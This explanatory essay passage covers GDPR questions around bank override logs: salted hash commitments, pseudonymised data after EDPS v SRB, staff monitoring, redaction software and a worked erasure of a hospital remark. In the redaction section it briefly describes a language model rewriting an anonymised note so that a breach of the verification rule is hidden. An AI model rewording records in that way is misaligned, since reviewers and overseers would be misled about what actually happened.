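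The EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the salt, however, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. On this view, nobody could then learn about her health from the commitment to the hospital remark.

The rest of the entry is still personal data for the bank because it contains PAY-7731, which the bank's payment system links to the customer's name. Retention periods apply to such identifiers too, so the bank will eventually have to delete that link. After that, the entry serves mainly to keep the chain intact.

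Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, handled the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017, according to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). It then collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some to an outside firm. The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Lawyers call such data **pseudonymised**. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people about this recipient.

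Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the court found pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, but that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, so the SRB could not avoid it by arguing that the recipient could not identify anyone.

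The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling more widely. They treat data as anonymous for a particular holder if the chance of identifying someone, by means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. An independent auditor who holds the bank's daily checkpoints without the log entries and their salts has almost no way to connect a checkpoint with the customer, so the checkpoint is probably not personal data for that auditor.

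If a reviewer receives coded records while working on the bank's behalf, the draft guidelines apply the bank's perspective, so the records are personal data for both. If the reviewer is independent but has a legal right to demand the customer's name, that right counts as a means of identification. A contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban. Most reviewers with enough access to do their job should therefore assume that the GDPR applies to them.

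The EU may soon change its law on personal data. The European Commission's proposed "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would revise the definition of personal data. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS expressed "marked unease" about the revision in February 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would keep the current definition and add an Article 25a setting out when pseudonymised data are personal.

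Critics doubt that the change is only a clarification. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, reports that identifiers such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Outsiders holding coded copies of override logs could then have no duty to erase them. But Parliament had not adopted a position when the article was published, and the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are still a draft, so a bank designing a log now should work with the existing definition.

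### The officer's own data

An override record contains more about the officer than about the customer. It shows who released the payment, how long they looked at the case, and the reason they gave. Since the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, it is hard to deny that this reason is personal data about the officer.

The bank may have set up the log to investigate fraud, but it could also use the log to monitor staff. The EDPB gives the example of a taxi firm that collects location data to plan routes, when the same data also show when drivers take breaks. Similarly, a manager could use times like the 101 seconds between opening and releasing the case to rank officers by speed. Article 5's limit on purposes should prevent this unless the bank has separately justified that use and told its staff.

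Fear of discipline can also spoil the evidence. Suppose an officer has checked nothing and must choose between "Urgent, not verified" and a false "Verified with customer". The truthful code brings a penalty *D*. The false one brings a larger penalty *L*, but only if the bank discovers it, which happens with probability *q*. If the officer considers only the penalties, honesty is the better choice when

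*D* < *qL*.

If the penalty for a false code is ten times the penalty for the truthful one but the bank checks only one release in 50, then *qL* is 0.2*D* and an officer does better by lying. The bank could cut the penalty for admitting haste to a tenth of its former level, or check more releases against the telephone records. Many officers would tell the truth anyway, but the reviewer will probably need the records of those under the most pressure.

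One approach, used in aviation, is to restrict how recordings can be used. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, states may not release cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. US airline rules also prevent the Federal Aviation Administration from using the recordings in civil penalty or licence cases. Pilots accept being recorded partly because such rules limit who can listen and why.

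EU Regulation 376/2014 applies a similar idea to aviation staff's reports of safety problems. Employers generally may not punish staff on the basis of such a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard for an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

However, such rules can shield wrongdoing. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The voice recording was central to establishing that he crashed the plane deliberately, and French prosecutors used it in their criminal inquiry. An absolute ban on using recordings outside safety investigations would have been indefensible in that case. In the payment case, a rule that kept the override record from the police would likewise protect an officer who was working with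 the fraudster.

A bank could protect officers who truthfully record a mistake, and withdraw that protection for fraud, knowingly false entries or extreme carelessness. Someone outside the officer's chain of command should decide whether the protection applies, since a manager may want to blame the officer for a badly designed screen. The protection should restrict how the bank uses the record but still let the reviewer see it. Otherwise the bank could cite staff privacy to hide its own failures.

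Officers may themselves need the records, as the subpostmasters did. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a netzpolitik.org article from November 2026, describes how Uber and Ola drivers used their GDPR right of access to find out how the companies' software affected their work. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified data. The article reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who argue that the Digital Omnibus would make such results harder to achieve, because an employer could refuse a request made to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

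The Council's version seems narrower. As Lewis Silkin describes it, an organisation would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as repeated requests made only to cause harm. An officer preparing a defence would not obviously fit that description. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, also warns that removing documentation duties can make violations harder for workers to prove. The officer in the payment case would need such documents to show that the menu did not define "Verified with customer".

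### Redacting notes automatically

A bank with thousands of notes will probably use software to remove personal details before showing them to outsiders. The software can miss a detail that identifies someone, or remove one that the reviewer needs.

A low rate of missed details can still expose many people. If the software finds each identifying detail with probability *p*, and misses are independent, it finds all *k* details in a note with probability *p*ᵏ. At 95% per detail, it has an 81% chance of finding all the details in a note with four. Nearly one in five such notes would still contain an identifying detail, so a bank should ask a vendor for the share of notes from which the software removes every identifying detail.

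Removing every name may not be enough either, because a combination of details can identify someone. The EDPB gives the example of a street where several people wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one person does both. The description "retired pilot, in hospital since the ferry accident" contains no name, but the woman's neighbours would recognise her.

Removing too much damages the evidence. Suppose a note reads "Daughter confirmed, customer in hospital", and redaction software changes it to "[Person] confirmed, [removed]". The reviewer can no longer tell that someone other than the customer approved the payment, which may be the most important fact in the note. "[Relative] confirmed" would have kept that fact and protected the family almost as well.

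Software that rewrites sentences is riskier than software that only blanks out words. A language model asked to make a note anonymous might change "customer rang me" to "spoke to customer by telephone". The bank's definition of "Verified with customer" requires the officer to have made the call, so the new wording would hide a breach of the rule.

To measure how much meaning is lost, the bank could give one group of reviewers the original notes and another the redacted ones, then ask both groups who called whom, who approved the payment and what the officer had checked. Differences between the groups' answers would show what information the software had removed. Counting missed names would not measure this loss, because software that deleted every word would miss no names.

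### The payment case: erasing the hospital remark

On 15 June 2026, seven weeks before the reviewer interviews the officer, the customer asks the bank to erase the remark about her hospital stay. The GDPR normally gives the bank one month to respond.

The bank has a reasonable case for refusing for now. She has disputed the payment, and the remark may help explain why the officer released it. The bank could restrict access to the text to the reviewer and the lawyers in the dispute, and erase it when the dispute ends. It should also tell her that the remark might help her own claim, because it suggests that a caller deceived the officer with a story about her. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the organisation no longer needs the data.

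Suppose she still wants the remark erased, and the bank decides it can defend itself without the remark. The case system stored each sentence of the note outside the log, with its own salt. The bank's external auditor reads both sentences and confirms which one the request covers. On 1 July, the bank destroys the second sentence and its salt in the case system, the separate store and the backups. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

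| Part of the record | Before 1 July | After 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Event, payment and officer | OV-5512, PAY-7731, staff number 2207 | Unchanged |
| Action and time | Release of EUR 48,000, 14:06:12 | Unchanged |
| Reason code | "Verified with customer", saved 14:06:09 | Unchanged |
| First sentence, outside the log | "Customer confirmed." | Unchanged |
| Commitment to the first sentence | 5e20 | 5e20 |
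| Second sentence, outside the log | "Payment late because of hospital stay." | Text and salt destroyed |
| Commitment to the second sentence | b81d | b81d |
| Hash of the whole entry | 03b8 | 03b8 |

The bank then adds an entry to the log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 53,440, 1 July 2026, 11:20 |
| Concerns | OV-5512, second sentence of the note |
| Kind of data | Personal circumstances of the customer |
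| Ground | Customer's request of 15 June |
| Ordered by | Head of data protection |
| Carried out by | Database administrator, staff number 3115 |
| Auditor's statement | "The sentence explained the timing of the payment. It did not describe any check." |

When the reviewer arrives, the hash of OV-5512 is still 03b8, so the chain and the auditor's checkpoints still match. The reviewer can establish who released the payment, when, on what authority and for what stated reason. The first sentence still matches its commitment. The telephone records still show an incoming call from an unknown number, which still supports the finding that the officer used the wrong code.

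The reviewer can no longer read the story that the caller may have told, and so has less evidence of why the officer trusted the caller. The auditor's statement only partly fills this gap. If the officer now claims that the missing sentence said "called back on the number on file", nobody can test the claim against b81d, because the salt is gone. But the auditor's statement settles that dispute, because it says the sentence described no check.

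The officer might also mention the hospital in the interview. The reviewer would then be re-recording the erased information and would need a new legal ground for keeping it. If the caller's explanation matters to the findings, the report can say that the caller "gave a personal reason for the delay", without mentioning health.

If the bank had kept the note as plain text in the chain, it would have had to either refuse the request or break every hash from 03b8 onwards. If the two sentences had shared one commitment, destroying the salt would also have made "Customer confirmed" impossible to verify.

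### Who should redact

In this example, the bank decided what to erase from a record of its own possible failure. That is hard to avoid, because the law makes the bank responsible for the data and requires it to answer the customer. But the bank does not have to let the people under review make or carry out the decision alone.

The bank's data protection officer is better placed than the fraud department, because Article 38 of the GDPR forbids an organisation to instruct its data protection officer on how to do the job or to dismiss them for doing it. But the role is largely advisory and many officers are employees, so a reviewer who suspects senior management needs more independence than the officer can offer.

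An outside custodian could hold the salts or keys, compare each text with its redacted version before the bank destroys anything, and sign a short statement of what the reviewer would lose. The GDPR still applies in full if the custodian holds the data on the bank's behalf, and the custodian's copy is another that somebody could steal. That risk is worth taking for disputed cases but probably not for every routine override. The bank should also stop automatic deletion as soon as someone disputes a payment, so that it doesn't destroy evidence by accident.

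If the originals still exist and the bank has only withheld parts of them, the reviewer can pick a random sample of redactions for the custodian to compare with the originals. METR's team had no such check at OpenAI. If 5% of the redactions were improper, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

Redacting the published report is a separate task. The reviewer can read sensitive details in confidence and leave them out of the report, so protecting the customer's privacy from the public does not justify withholding those details from the reviewer. The bank should be able to propose removals from the report, and the custodian should settle disagreements. Where the bank insists on a removal, the report can mark the place and give the general reason, so readers know something is missing.
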